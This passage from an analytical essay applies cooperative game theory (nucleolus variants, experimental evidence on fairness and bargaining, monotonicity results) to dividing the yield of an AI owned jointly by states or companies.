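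Other ways of measuring complaints give other rules, but the partners still lower the largest complaint first and then the next. *TU-games with utilities* (2024) covers a very general case, in which each coalition has its own function for converting its excess into dissatisfaction. If every coalition has the same rising function, neither the order of the complaints nor the result changes. The partners therefore only need to agree on how to compare one group's shortfall with another's.

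### Complaints per head

The weak ε-core, which Dragan, in *On Quasi-cores, the Shapley Value and the Semivalues*, attributes to Shapley and Shubik, lets every coalition fall short by ε for each of its members:

x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε|S|

The weak least core is the weak ε-core for the smallest ε at which it contains any allocation. The per-capita nucleolus narrows the choice further by dividing each coalition's excess by its number of members and then comparing the ordered lists as before.

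Measuring complaints per head changes nothing in the three-partner example, because the groups that fall short are all pairs. In the four-partner example, AB, ACD and BCD are each 10 short under the nucleolus. That is 5 per head for AB and 3⅓ for ACD and BCD, so AB now has the largest complaint.

Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, show that the weak least core can be found in two steps. The first is to find the smallest total payment that would satisfy every coalition. The second is to reduce every partner's payment by the same amount so that the total equals what the project yields. Here the smallest total is 135, with 55 for A, 45 for B and 35 for C and D together. The project yields 120, so each of the four partners gives up 3.75, a quarter of the shortfall of 15. This leaves A with 51.25, B with 41.25, and C and D with 27.5 between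 them.

The per-capita nucleolus divides the 27.5 between C and D according to the next-largest complaints. ABC could make 108 and receives 92.5 plus C's share, so its excess is 15.5 − C. ABD could make 100 and receives 92.5 plus D's share, which is 120 − C, so its excess is C − 20. Both groups have three members, so their complaints per head are equal when their excesses are equal, which happens when C gets 17.75 and D gets 9.75.

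| Coalition | Excess at (50, 40, 19, 11) | Per head | Excess at (51.25, 41.25, 17.75, 9.75) | Per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| ACD | 10 | 3.33 | 11.25 | 3.75 |
| BCD | 10 | 3.33 | 11.25 | 3.75 |
| ABC | −1 | −0.33 | −2.25 | −0.75 |
| ABD | −1 | −0.33 | −2.25 | −0.75 |

The best argument for counting heads is that each partner decides for itself whether to leave. In *Epsilon Cores of Games with Limited Side Payments* (2015), a coalition has an objection only if it can gain at least ε for each member. If every member needs the same gain to risk leaving, a group of six needs three times as much in total as a group of two.

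The main objection is that the result depends on who counts as one partner. If C and D merged into a single company, the game would be the three-partner example and the company would receive 30. As two companies they together receive 27.5, because the rule makes both contribute to the shortfall. With a yield of 150, the effect reverses. The project could then satisfy every group with 15 to spare, and C and D would together receive 42.5 as two companies but 40 as one.

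The problem is clearer when an idle fourth partner joins A, B and C. The smallest payment that satisfies everyone is still 135, with nothing for the newcomer, but the 15-unit shortfall is now split equally among four partners instead of three. The newcomer has to pay 3.75 into a project from which it gets nothing, and A, B and C each gain 1.25. Young and colleagues credit Reinhard Selten with noticing that the rule mishandles such partners. J. H. Grotte proposed requiring that every partner receive at least its stand-alone worth, which in this example restores the shares of 50, 40 and 30 and leaves the newcomer with nothing.

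### Complaints as a share of worth

The proportional version divides each excess by the coalition's worth instead. Its first step is to find the smallest t for which some allocation gives every coalition at least

(1 − t) v(S)

Young and colleagues find the allocation almost as before, except that every partner gives up the same percentage of its payment. In the three-partner example, scaling the payments of 55, 45 and 35 down to a total of 120 gives about 48.9 for A, 40 for B and 31.1 for C. Each pair then receives eight-ninths of its worth, so its worth is 12.5% above its payment. The shortfall is about 11.1 for A and B together, 10 for A and C, and 8.9 for B and C.

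Percentages have the advantage of not depending on how many partners a group has. In the four-partner example, C and D together receive 31.1, the same as a single company would in their place, and an idle partner neither pays nor receives anything. The measure also fits the common view that giving up 10 is a larger sacrifice for a group that could make 20 than for one that could make 100.

But percentages work poorly when a group is worth little or nothing. In an example from Young and colleagues, three towns need water. Each outer town could save $0.4 million by building a plant with the middle town, while the two outer towns would save nothing by building one together. All three together would save $1.6 million.

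| Measure of complaint | Outer town | Middle town | Outer town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $0.533m | $0.533m | $0.533m |
| Per head | $0.4m | $0.8m | $0.4m |
| Proportion | 0 | $1.6m | 0 |

The proportional rule gives the middle town the whole saving, even though three-quarters of it exists only because both outer towns take part. An outer town is worth nothing alone, so any percentage of its worth is also zero. The only smaller groups with any worth are the two pairs that include the middle town, and both pairs do best when that town receives everything.

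The result can also depend on which income the partners include. Suppose A again has a patent that earns 30 a year. The proportional shares become 77.3, 40.9 and 31.8, so A's share rises by only 28.4 and the other two partners get the rest of the patent income. Young and colleagues avoid this by counting only what a group saves compared with its members acting separately, so A keeps the full 30. But their method always assigns zero value to a partner acting alone, which is why the outer towns got nothing.

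### What it costs to leave, and who bears the cost

Each measure corresponds to a different kind of exit cost. *Approximate cores of games and economies with clubs* gives the cost of forming a coalition as one reason to study approximate cores. The next table shows how high such a cost would have to be to keep all four partners together, by chosen division and by how the cost is levied.

| Division of the 120 | Flat cost per group | Cost per member | Cost as a share of the group's worth |
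|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleolus (50, 40, 19, 11) | 10 | 5 | 12.5% |
| Per-capita (51.25, 41.25, 17.75, 9.75) | 11.25 | 3.75 | 14.1% |
| Proportional (48.9, 40, 19.6, 11.5) | 11.1 | 5.6 | 11.1% |

Each version of the rule chooses a division that keeps groups from leaving with the lowest exit cost of its own kind. The plain excess suits a flat cost, such as retraining. The per-capita version suits a cost that grows with the number of departing partners, such as lost computing time or a deposit that each one forfeits. The proportional version suits a cost that takes a share of the group's income, such as a ban on selling to some customers or a delay before the new system earns anything.

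The differences between the divisions matter only when the loss from leaving is near the limit. If every departing member would lose 4 units, the per-capita division would hold but the nucleolus would not, since A and B would together gain 10 by leaving and lose only 8. If every departing member would lose 6, all three divisions would hold, and the partners would need some other reason to choose among them.

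### Partners who represent very different numbers of people

The per-capita nucleolus counts each partner as one head, however many people that partner represents. Young and colleagues applied their rules to a water scheme for 18 municipalities in southern Sweden, which they combined into six groups. One group, around Malmö, had 287,300 people and another had 26,800. Under the per-capita nucleolus, the large group saves 2.27 million kronor compared with building alone and the small one saves 6.97 million, or about 8 and 260 kronor per resident. The plain nucleolus is less lopsided, with savings of 2.49 and 5.91 million.

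The partners could count residents instead. Solymosi (2019), in *Weighted nucleoli and dually essential coalitions (extended version)*, studies versions of both rules that give each coalition a weight, which could be the population its members represent. Suppose A represents 60 million people, B 30 million and C 10 million. The partners then divide the 15-unit shortfall from the 135 in proportion to population, so A gives up 9 units, B 4.5 and C 1.5. This leaves them with 46, 40.5 and 33.5 units, and each pair is 1.5 units short for every 10 million people it represents.

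A now gets 4 less than under the nucleolus because its share has to support more people. The measure records loss per person, and a loss spread over more people is smaller for each of them. But few governments would accept a charter under which a larger population means a smaller share. With a yield of 150, there is a surplus to spread instead of a shortfall, and the same weights would give A 64, compared with 60 under the nucleolus.

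Population weights therefore make sense if the harm from leaving grows with population, for example because citizens would lose a service they use every day. They are a poor way to direct benefits to the partners with the most people. Partners with that aim could instead distribute part of the yield by population before they apply either rule. The Swedish region chose to share the whole cost by population. That method is simple, but in Young and colleagues' figures it charges the Malmö group 34.2 million kronor for water the group could supply alone for 20.8 million.

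### Counting the power to refuse

All the measures so far start from what a group could obtain by leaving. A group may also have power because the others need it. Sudhölter (1997), in *The Modified Nucleolus*, proposes a rule that counts both. What a coalition T can deny the others is

v*(T) = v(N) − v(N∖T)

where N∖T is everyone outside T. This is the amount that the project would lose without T. The modified nucleolus adds the shortfall of one coalition from its worth to the shortfall of another from what it can deny, and makes the largest such sum as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on.

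If T receives less than the project would lose without it, the partners outside T receive more than they could make alone, by the same amount. The rule can therefore be stated more simply as minimising the largest gap between the complaints of any two coalitions. Sudhölter and Peleg call these gaps envies.

At (50, 40, 30), the largest complaint in the three-partner example is 10, while A receives 50 more than it could make alone. That surplus counts as a complaint of −50, so the gap between the largest and smallest complaints is 60. The modified nucleolus gives A and B 43⅓ each and C 33⅓. The largest complaint rises to 13⅓, for the pairs AB and AC, but no partner receives more than 43⅓ above what it could make alone, so the gap falls to 56⅔. A no longer receives more than B because the rule takes into account that neither can make anything alone.

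The division changes much more when one partner is indispensable. When A can make 12 with either B or C, the nucleolus gives A everything. Sudhölter points out that B and C can also keep A from making anything by forming a "syndicate". Together they have as much power to block as A does, so the modified nucleolus gives A 6 and the others 3 each. B and C get what they would by bargaining as one, without having to maintain an alliance.

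The drawback is that A and B now receive 9 when they could make 12. A stable but harsh division exists, but the rule does not select it. Sudhölter proves that this cannot happen in convex games, where the modified nucleolus is always in the core. The earlier Lorenz dominance argument for the nucleolus does not help to choose between the two rules, because Sudhölter and Peleg show that both pass the test.

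For a joint AI, the modified nucleolus fits best if partners can stop the system but cannot take it with them. If the computers that run the model are spread over several countries, for instance, a group might be able to halt it but not to build another. Ignoring the core is much more dangerous if groups can readily leave with a working copy. A third rule that uses both kinds of power, the min-prenucleolus of Derks and colleagues, uses the smaller of v(S) and v*(S). In a superadditive game v(S) is never the larger, so this rule gives the same division as the nucleolus.

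### When being satisfied is enough

The last dispute is over whether to equalise the safety margins of groups that already receive at least their worth, as the nucleolus does. Orshan and Sudhölter (2009), in *The positive core of a cooperative game*, count the complaints of these groups as zero. With complaints counted this way, the positive core is the set of allocations that minimise the largest complaint, then the next largest, and so on. To find it, the partners run the same linear programs as for the nucleolus and stop once no positive complaint remains to be lowered.

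In the four-partner example, the positive core still gives A 50 and B 40, and C and D share the remaining 30. C can get anything from 18 to 20, compared with 8 to 30 in the least core. The positive core therefore includes the split of 18 and 12 that D would prefer. In the three-partner example, the positive core contains only (50, 40, 30).

Orshan and Sudhölter also give partners who value consistency a reason to take the positive core seriously. They consider rules that always allow at least one division and may allow several. Such a rule must be covariant, and it must never give a partner more than the most that partner adds to any group or less than the least. It must survive renegotiation in Davis and Maschler's sense, and any new agreement it allows the renegotiating partners must be part of a division it allows for everyone. At least one allowed division must treat interchangeable partners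 alike. If there are infinitely many potential players, only three rules meet these conditions: the prenucleolus, the positive core, and the interior of the positive core, which in the example excludes the end points 18 and 20.

The positive core has the weakness that it may barely narrow the choice of division. When the core is non-empty, the positive core is identical to it, so three partners who net 60 from a shared training bill could split the 60 as 20, 20 and 20 or as 50, 10 and 0. The positive core can also allow interchangeable partners to receive different amounts. In one of Orshan and Sudhölter's examples, four players in symmetrical positions have nothing to divide, and the positive core allows two of them to pay 1 unit each to the other two.

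Whether this freedom is useful depends on how much the partners trust their estimates. If the worth of ABC is 109 rather than 108, a split of 18 and 12 leaves that group 1 unit short, while the nucleolus's split of 19 and 11 gives it exactly 109. If the worths are reliable, or the agreement is binding and only real shortfalls matter, the partners can use the spare 2 units for something else, such as a more equal division between C and D.

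## Whether people accept such divisions: the laboratory evidence

The Talmudic and airport precedents are little evidence of how people react when some group must accept less than it could secure outside. Experiments offer better evidence. In some, people with nothing at stake divide money among others, which shows what they consider fair. In others, people bargain for themselves, which shows what they will agree to and whom they leave out. Partners would need the nucleolus most when the core is empty, but most of the games in these experiments have a non-empty core.

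### What impartial judges choose

Three musicians can earn $900 by playing as a trio. As duos, the first and second could earn $800, the first and third $600, and the second and third $400. None of them can perform alone, and they ask an outsider to divide the $900. In an experiment at Brown University, de Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, put this case and six others to 85 people. (The journal version dates from 2022.)

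| Division of the $900 | First | Second | Third | Largest shortfall of a duo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleolus | $500 | $300 | $100 | $0 |
| Shapley value | $400 | $300 | $200 | $100 |
| Average answer | $374 | $296 | $231 | $131 |
| Equal division | $300 | $300 | $300 | $200 |

The three duos could earn $1,800 in total, exactly twice what the trio earns, so the nucleolus is the only division in the core. On average, the judges left the first two musicians $131 short of their fee as a duo, although the nucleolus would have left nobody short. Almost a third of the judges chose $300 each. But they knew that the trio would perform whatever they decided, so a dissatisfied duo could not break up the group.

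The musicians were fictional, but in two other versions, with 89 and 112 judges, the recipients were real participants. Each held a basket of imaginary objects, such as parts of a bicycle. The baskets had value only when combined. In one version the recipients won the objects by answering quiz questions, and in the other they got them at random. The judges saw the value of each pair of baskets and of all three together, and divided the total. One randomly chosen decision set the recipients' payments, while the judges' pay did not depend on how they divided the money.

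In all three versions, the average answers lay close to a line between equal division and the Shapley value, which pays people their average contribution:

share = equal share + δ × (Shapley share − equal share)

The estimate of δ was 0.37 in both basket versions and 0.61 for the musicians. Winning the baskets in a quiz made no difference, perhaps because the judges could not tell how hard the quiz was.

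De Clippel and Rozen then compared how well three models fitted each judge's answers. These were a mix of this kind (with δ fitted to each judge), the nucleolus, and the variant of the Dutta–Ray rule in which every member of a breakaway group must gain. The mix fitted best for 93.7% of the judges in the quiz version, 92.1% in the random version and 88.1% in the musicians' version. The nucleolus fitted best for 3.8%, 5.9% and 8.3%, respectively.

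These percentages don't establish that the judges favoured the Shapley value, because the mix includes equal division as a special case. When de Clippel and Rozen allowed only four values of δ, pure equal division fitted about 38% of the judges in the quiz version and the pure Shapley value only 5%. In four of the seven games, including the musicians', the Shapley value lies exactly halfway between equal division and the nucleolus. Putting 37% of the weight on the Shapley value in those games gives the same shares as putting about 18% on the nucleolus, so we cannot tell from them which of the two rules the judges were moving towards when they departed from equality.

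Another pair of games separates the rules better. In the first, one recipient could make $40 with either of the other two, who could make nothing together, and all three together could also make $40. In the second, all three together could make $70 and nothing else changed. The nucleolus changes from (40, 0, 0) to (40, 15, 15), so the indispensable recipient gets none of the extra $30. The judges in the quiz version gave everyone about $10 more, and their average division rose from (17.70, 11.42, 10.88) to (27.71, 21.57, 20.72). The Shapley value and equal division both give each recipient exactly $10 more.

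The $40 game has the same form as the earlier case of a sole supplier of chips. The judges gave the recipient in the supplier's position between 44% and 54%, depending on the version, compared with two-thirds under the Shapley value. In a game where one recipient contributed nothing, only about three judges in ten gave that person nothing, and the person's average share was between 16% and 22%.

If judges treated A, B and C in the same way, they would give A about 42 or 43 of the 120 units and C about 37 or 38. A and B together would then be 17 or 18 units short, compared with 10 under the nucleolus. But this is a projection, because none of the seven games has an empty core. In five of them, raising any pair's value by a dollar would empty the core.

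### Judging when some group must lose

Ten of the games in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games* (d'Eon and Larson, 2020) do have an empty core. The judges were online workers in the United States. After removing careless responses, d'Eon and Larson had 75 people in their first experiment, which used 11 games, and 74 in their second, which used 17. Each person divided 60 pieces of gold among three fictional characters playing a video game together. Unlike the musicians, the characters could often earn something alone. They did not test the nucleolus, but anyone can calculate it from the worths.

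One of these games closely resembles the three-partner example. A could make 20 alone, B 10 and C nothing. A and B could make 60 as a pair, A and C 50, and B and C 40, while all three could make 60. An equal split leaves the pairs 20, 10 and 0 short, as 40/40/40 did in the three-partner example. The nucleolus is (30, 20, 10), which leaves every pair 10 short. At least 25 of the 75 judges still chose the equal split. The other judges' answers cannot distinguish between support for the nucleolus and support for the Shapley value, because the two are identical in this game.

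A second game without a core gives clearer evidence against the nucleolus. A could make 20 alone, and B and C could make 5 each. A and B could make 60 together, B and C 45, and A and C 30, while all three could again make 60. The nucleolus is (20, 35, 5), which favours B because B belongs to the two most valuable pairs. The Shapley value is (25, 25, 10). Most of the judges' answers lay between an equal split and giving everything to A. They rewarded A for what it could make alone and gave B no credit for being the most valuable ally.

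In nine of the ten games, including this one, the players would earn more in total if they did not all work together. Here, A and B as a pair and C alone would make 65 in total, so a judge might reasonably wonder why all three had joined forces. The exception is the game that resembles the three-partner example, so only that game gives direct evidence on fairness with an empty core.

The emphasis on what people can do alone also appeared in many of the other games, including several with a non-empty core. D'Eon and Larson conclude that the worths of single players often take precedence over those of pairs. This suggests that outsiders would readily accept a larger share of a joint AI's benefits for a state with a strong national programme. They may be less willing to reward a state for an alliance it could form but has not. The nucleolus counts both kinds of outside option in the same way.

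The setting probably encouraged equal splits. One participant said that people who play such games together usually share the loot evenly, whatever each of them did. D'Eon and Larson suspect that a merger between companies would prompt more calculation. Participants gave contributions more weight in the musicians' version, which fits that guess.

### What people agree to when they bargain for themselves

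Bargainers may use advantages that a judge would ignore. In *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining*, Lu and Stancsics (2024) had 144 students in Zurich bargain in groups of three. In the main sessions, a group could earn 100 points if all three members agreed. One member, the big player, could instead agree with just one of the others to earn 10, 30 or 90 points, depending on the session. The other two could earn nothing without the big player. Each group had five minutes to reach an agreement in an open chat, and students who had done better in an earlier computer task were more likely to be the big player.

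| Worth of the big player with one other | Big player's share: nucleolus | Big player's share: Shapley value | Big player's share: average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33⅓ | 36⅔ | 34 |
| 30 | 33⅓ | 43⅓ | 35 |
| 90 | 90 | 63⅓ | 41 |

The nucleolus gives equal shares as long as a pair can make no more than a third of the total. It therefore predicts no change between the first two sessions and a jump in the third. The results follow that pattern, but the jump was about 6 points instead of the predicted 57. Lu and Stancsics conclude that the nucleolus correctly predicted the direction of the change but not its size.

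Even the direction of the results only weakly supports the nucleolus. A mix of three parts equal division to one part Shapley value would predict 34, 36 and 41. The rise from 34 to 36 is too small for an experiment of this size to detect reliably, so the results fit this mix about as well as a mix of equal division and the nucleolus.

When a pair was worth 90, the nucleolus would have given the other two players 5 points each. Some students proposed divisions that included everyone and gave the big player a large share, but no group accepted one. Big players got more than 50 points only by leaving somebody out. This fits results from the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes a division and the other must accept it or leave both with nothing. People often refuse offers below a fifth of the total, and 5 points was only a twentieth.

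Most groups kept all three players in, and the most common result was an equal or nearly equal split. Under that split, the big player and one of the others together received about 67 points, although they could have made 90 on their own. A complaint of 23 points was therefore often not enough to break up the group.

In a survey afterwards, the students strongly supported the principle behind the core, that no group should be able to gain by leaving. Yet their agreements almost always violated it when a pair was worth 90. Lu and Stancsics point out that some students may have misunderstood the question. Partners who write such a principle into a charter might still reject the resulting shares once they see them.

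The Zurich games all have nonempty cores, as does the game that J. Keith Murnighan and Alvin Roth studied in 1977, in which a monopolist could earn the full amount with either of two other players. According to Lu and Stancsics, the players' divisions in that game came close to the Shapley value, and monopolists got less when the players could communicate more. The judges at Brown gave a recipient in the same position only about half. A player in a strong position may therefore get more by bargaining than an outsider would award, though still less than under the nucleolus.

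Partners in a joint AI would probably divide its yield every year, and repetition can change how people bargain. John Nash, Rosemarie Nagel, Axel Ockenfels and Reinhard Selten (2012) had groups of three play 40 rounds, with one member dividing the joint earnings in each. De Clippel and Rozen report that this member always either took more than the others or divided equally, and that aggressive demands from one player were correlated with aggressive demands from the rest. The shares in each round therefore depended heavily on who divided the earnings. A fixed rule such as the nucleolus would at least remove that source of conflict.

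### Whether anyone gets left out

An agreement on shares is useful to a joint project only if it includes all the partners. Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues studied such agreements among groups of four students at Osaka University in *An experimental Nash program* (2023). In the free-form version of the bargaining, players had five to six minutes to make, change and withdraw offers or demands. The next table covers 172 groups for each game. Player 1 was the weakest or nearly the weakest of the four players, and in game 2 added no value to any coalition.

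| Game | Worth per head, all four | Worth per head, players 2, 3 and 4 | All four agreed | Players 2, 3 and 4 left player 1 out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 20 | 84% | 2% |
| 2 | 25 | 33⅓ | 12% | 63% |
| 3 | 50 | 53⅓ | 59% | 24% |
| 4 | 50 | 40 | 77% | 4% |

The core is non-empty in all four games, so the four players could always have stayed together and divided the total so that no group got less than it could make alone. Players 2, 3 and 4 often excluded player 1 only in games 2 and 3, where splitting what the three of them could make equally gave each more than an equal four-way split of the whole. Excluding player 1 lost no points in game 2, but in game 3 it lost 40 of the 200 that all four could have earned. In game 3, players 2, 3 and 4 could have taken 54 each, slightly more than an equal share of what they could make without player 1, and still left 38 for player 1.

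An attachment to equal shares would explain this pattern. If people expect everyone in a group to get the same, the simplest way for the stronger members to get more is to make the group smaller. In the three-partner example, equal division could lead A and B to exclude C, because they would get 50 each as a pair but only 40 each with C included. The nucleolus would give A 50, B 40 and C 30, so A would no longer gain by splitting equally with B alone, but B still would.

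The bargaining procedure also affected how often everyone agreed. Chessa and colleagues compared free bargaining with two procedures in which players moved one at a time, starting with a randomly chosen player. In theory, both procedures lead everyone to cooperate, with average shares equal to the Shapley value, but all four players agreed in only 55% of groups in game 1 and 28% in game 3, well below the figures for free bargaining. One likely reason is that such procedures favour whoever moves first, and the others can refuse a division they think is unfair. Partners who adopt a fixed rule for the shares do not need such a procedure.

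Being able to chat helped players reach agreement in some of the games. In game 3, when players made offers, all four agreed in 74% of groups with a chat and 52% of groups without one. The chat also made equal division more common.

Idle players did much better in Zurich than in Osaka. Lu and Stancsics ran a fourth session in which two players could earn 100 points together and the third added nothing. The third player got about 20 points on average, and got something in 48 of 60 rounds. The Zurich students sent about 25 messages per round, compared with two to five in the Osaka groups that had a chat.

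The rules also differed on when an agreement became final. In Osaka, it took effect as soon as every member of the smaller group had accepted it, so the person left out had no chance to make a better offer. In Zurich, players could change their minds until time ran out, and many exclusions came in the last seconds, leaving no time to reply. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but they suggest that the founding agreement could include a simple precaution, a notice period before any smaller group's separate deal takes effect.

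Takaaki Shinoda and Yukihiko Funaki (2022) ran the bargaining experiment that bears most directly on an empty core. According to Lu and Stancsics, it examines how the existence of a core affects what three players agree to. The second half of the paper's title is "The Weakest Coalition is Ignored". In the three-partner example, the weakest pair is B and C, who could make 80. If everyone ignored that option, the core would no longer be empty. A division of 70 for A, 30 for B and 20 for C would give the other two pairs exactly what they could make. The nucleolus gives A only 50 because it counts the complaint of B and C in full, so partners who disregard weak alliances would find it too generous to C.

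### From students to states and companies

The sums in these experiments were small. In Zurich, a point was worth 0.6 francs and the students received their average over five rounds. A big player who got 90 points in one round instead of 41 would therefore have earned about 6 francs more. People may be willing to give up that much to avoid an argument with two strangers. A government that stood to lose a large part of the yield from a powerful AI would have much more reason to insist on its outside options, so the experiments probably understate how much bargaining power would affect the shares.

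Higher stakes would not necessarily bring the result close to the nucleolus, though. A minister who accepts a twentieth of a joint project has to defend that share at home and may prefer no deal to a humiliating one, whereas a student who accepts 5 points out of 100 loses only a little pride. Companies may be more willing to take a small profit, but their boards also compare their terms with their partners'.

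Equal division is also a more obvious choice in a laboratory than it would be between states. The students were anonymous and similar to one another, and they got their roles by luck or after a short task. Equal shares per state would not mean equal shares per citizen, or equal returns on what each state has invested. States that wanted equality would first have to agree on what to equalise, so they could not settle on an equal division within a few minutes, as many of the students did.

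De Clippel and Rozen found that judges who had studied economics or a related subject put about 0.2 more weight on the Shapley value, but the evidence was weak and the effect appeared only among those aged 20 or over. Professional negotiators and their advisers might also give more weight to what each partner contributes, and perhaps to what each coalition could do alone.

Two other differences limit the comparison. The students knew exactly what every group was worth, whereas partners in a joint AI would argue about those figures. The students' agreements also did not have to last, because nobody could leave once the time was up. The experiments therefore test whether people will agree to a division, but not whether a group with a complaint of 10 units would still be in the partnership five years later.

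When people could see their outside options clearly, they did not act as if they owed a group everything it could make elsewhere, and they refused divisions that left a necessary participant with almost nothing. These are the findings that carry over best. Partners who adopt the nucleolus will therefore probably have to explain it, especially when it gives one of them a very small share. When the core is empty, they can give the arbitrator's answer that no other division would make the largest complaint smaller. Participants in the experiments described here did not receive that explanation before they chose.

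All the judges and bargainers were people. Lu and Stancsics used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, only to sort the chat messages by topic. If partners let AI agents negotiate for them, the agents could compare every coalition's complaint in seconds, which few students could do in five minutes. Whether the agents would also refuse a one-twentieth share would depend on their training and instructions, and can't be predicted from these experiments.

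## How the shares move when the AI becomes more valuable

Partners sign an agreement once but divide the yield every year, and an AI that yields 120 in its first year may later yield several times as much. Their rule has to produce acceptable shares for totals that nobody knows when they sign. To compare the rules, we keep the worths of the three pairs at 100, 90 and 80 and let V, the worth of the whole project, rise from 120.

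### Growth that needs all three partners

Up to V = 240, the nucleolus gives A, B and C

(V/3 + 10, V/3, V/3 − 10)

so each partner gets a third of every extra unit, and A stays 20 ahead of C. Each pair's complaint is 90 − 2V/3, which falls from 10 at V = 120 to zero at V = 135, where the core becomes non-empty.

| V | Nucleolus | Shapley value | Per-capita nucleolus | Proportional nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
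| 120 | 50, 40, 30 | 45, 40, 35 | 50, 40, 30 | 48.9, 40, 31.1 |
| 135 | 55, 45, 35 | 50, 45, 40 | 55, 45, 35 | 55, 45, 35 |
| 240 | 90, 80, 70 | 85, 80, 75 | 90, 80, 70 | 97.8, 80, 62.2 |
| 270 | 95, 90, 85 | 95, 90, 85 | 100, 90, 80 | 110, 90, 70 |
| 300 | 100, 100, 100 | 105, 100, 95 | 110, 100, 90 | 122.2, 100, 77.8 |

Above V = 240, the nucleolus closes the gaps between the partners' shares. When extra value is split equally, a pair's safety margin grows by two-thirds of each extra unit and a single partner's by only a third. At V = 240, every pair receives 70 more than it could make outside, and C, who could make nothing alone, also has a margin of 70. C's margin is then among the smallest, so the rule starts giving C half of each extra unit. Between 260 and 280, A's share stays at 95 while B's rises to match it. From V = 300, three times the worth of the best pair, the division is equal.

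The same happens in any game where only the worth of the grand coalition grows. Once that worth is large enough, the smallest margins are all those of single partners, and the nucleolus gives each partner its stand-alone worth plus an equal share of the rest. At V = 300, A and B together receive 200 and could make only 100 on their own, so the option of leaving with B gives A little reason to claim a larger share, even if A is still the most useful ally.

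The Shapley value stays at (V/3 + 5, V/3, V/3 − 5) however large V becomes, and it is in the core once V reaches 142.5. A gets more under the nucleolus when V is below 270 and more under the Shapley value when V is above 270. A partner in A's position who expects rapid growth therefore has reason to argue for the Shapley value, while C has reason to argue for the nucleolus.

### Growth that partners can take with them

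Partners who improve a shared AI also learn how to build one without the full group, so the pairs' worths will probably grow too. If every worth doubles, so does every share, a property that Iñarra and colleagues list as part of covariance. Each pair's shortfall also doubles, from 10 to 20, and the core stays empty for as long as all the worths grow in proportion. The largest complaint falls only if the joint yield rises by more than 1.5 units for each unit that every pair gains.

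Uneven growth can leave the weaker partner with less. Suppose V rises from 120 to 150, but A and B learn the most from the work and could now make 130 as a pair, up from 100. The nucleolus moves from (50, 40, 30) to (70, 60, 20), so C loses 10 while the project gains 30. This is also the only division in the core, which requires that A and B together receive at least 130 and so leaves C at most 20. As long as the pairs have the smallest margins, each unit added to V raises C's share by a third of a unit, and each unit added to what A and B could make as a pair reduces C's share by two-thirds of a unit.

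### When a larger total leaves a partner with less

In that case, C could at least see why its share fell, because A and B had gained a better alternative. A rule is aggregate-monotonic if a rise in v(N) alone never reduces anyone's share. It is coalitionally monotonic if a rise in the worth of any one coalition, with all other worths unchanged, never reduces the share of any member of that coalition. Coalitional monotonicity implies aggregate monotonicity, because the grand coalition N is itself a coalition.

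The nucleolus fails even the first condition. The four-partner example shows this if its total rises and the other worths stay the same.

| V | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50 | 40 | 19 | 11 |
| 135 | 55 | 45 | 21.5 | 13.5 |
| 147 | 59 | 49 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| 159 | 63 | 53 | 21.5 | 21.5 |

When the project's value rises from 135 to 147, C's share falls by 2. The groups AB, ACD and BCD still determine the shares of A and B, and the combined share of C and D rises from 35 to 39. If C and D split those 4 extra units equally, C would have 23.5 and D 15.5. The group ABC would then receive 23.5 more than it could make on its own, while D would receive only 15.5 more than it could make alone. The rule equalises these two margins by moving 4 units from C to D.

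This transfer is not needed to keep any group from leaving, because D could make nothing alone and every group already receives more than it could make outside the project. C would be better off if the project's value stayed at 135, so it has a reason to obstruct an upgrade that would benefit the others.

Izquierdo and Rafels report in *Coalitionally Monotonic Set-solutions for Cooperative TU Games* that Nimrod Megiddo found the first game of this kind, with nine players, in 1974. They also report that Toru Hokari found in 2000 that the nucleolus can fail in the same way in convex games with four or more players. Convex games always have a non-empty core, so even a project whose members have strong reasons to stay together can have this problem.

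### A cost overrun in southern Sweden

The water scheme that Young and colleagues studied shows the same effect with realistic figures. The six groups of municipalities could supply themselves jointly for 83.82 million kronor. The researchers then suppose that the joint scheme costs 4 million more, while all the alternatives cost the same as before. The next table shows how much each group's bill would change, in millions of kronor.

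| Group | Nucleolus | Per-capita nucleolus | Proportional nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ängelholm and neighbours | +0.41 | +0.67 | +0.25 |
| Helsingborg and neighbours | +1.19 | +0.67 | +0.74 |
| Kävlinge and Lomma | −0.49 | +0.67 | +1.20 |
| Lund | +1.19 | +0.67 | +1.17 |
| Malmö and neighbours | +0.84 | +0.67 | +0.32 |
| Trelleborg and neighbours | +0.84 | +0.67 | +0.32 |

If the project went over budget, the nucleolus would reduce what Kävlinge and Lomma pay from 5.00 million to 4.51 million. A standard method for sharing the costs of American reservoirs has the same fault, and would reduce their payment by 0.16 million.

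The per-capita nucleolus avoids this because the payments it starts from do not depend on the total, so an overrun raises every group's payment by the same amount. Young and colleagues question whether groups with such different stakes should share an overrun equally. They prefer the proportional nucleolus, which divides the overrun in proportion to what each group saves by taking part. Kävlinge and Lomma receive about 30% of the saving under that rule, so they bear about 30% of the overrun.

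Their argument for aggregate monotonicity is that partners usually agree on a rule before they know what the project will cost, and then abandon their alternatives. After that, only the total can change, so the rule should at least respond sensibly when it does. The argument fits a joint AI if joining means closing down rival projects. If groups of partners can still leave, it covers only part of the problem, because the groups' worths will keep changing.

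### Young's theorem

The Shapley value is coalitionally monotonic, but its division can lie outside a non-empty core. H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that, with five or more players, no coalitionally monotonic rule always selects from the core when the core is non-empty. Housman and Clark (1998), in *Core and monotonic allocation methods*, extended the result to four players and found that infinitely many rules satisfy both conditions with three.

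*Monotonic core solutions* (Arin, 2010) uses a game to give a short proof for four partners. Suppose partners 1 and 2 each bring a batch of chips, and partners 3 and 4 each bring a power supply. One batch with one power supply yields 12, so all four partners together can make 24.

Partners 1 and 3 must receive at least 12 together, and so must 2 and 4. The total is 24, so each pair gets exactly 12. The same holds for 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. So in every core division, partners 1 and 2 each receive the same amount p, and partners 3 and 4 each receive 12 − p.

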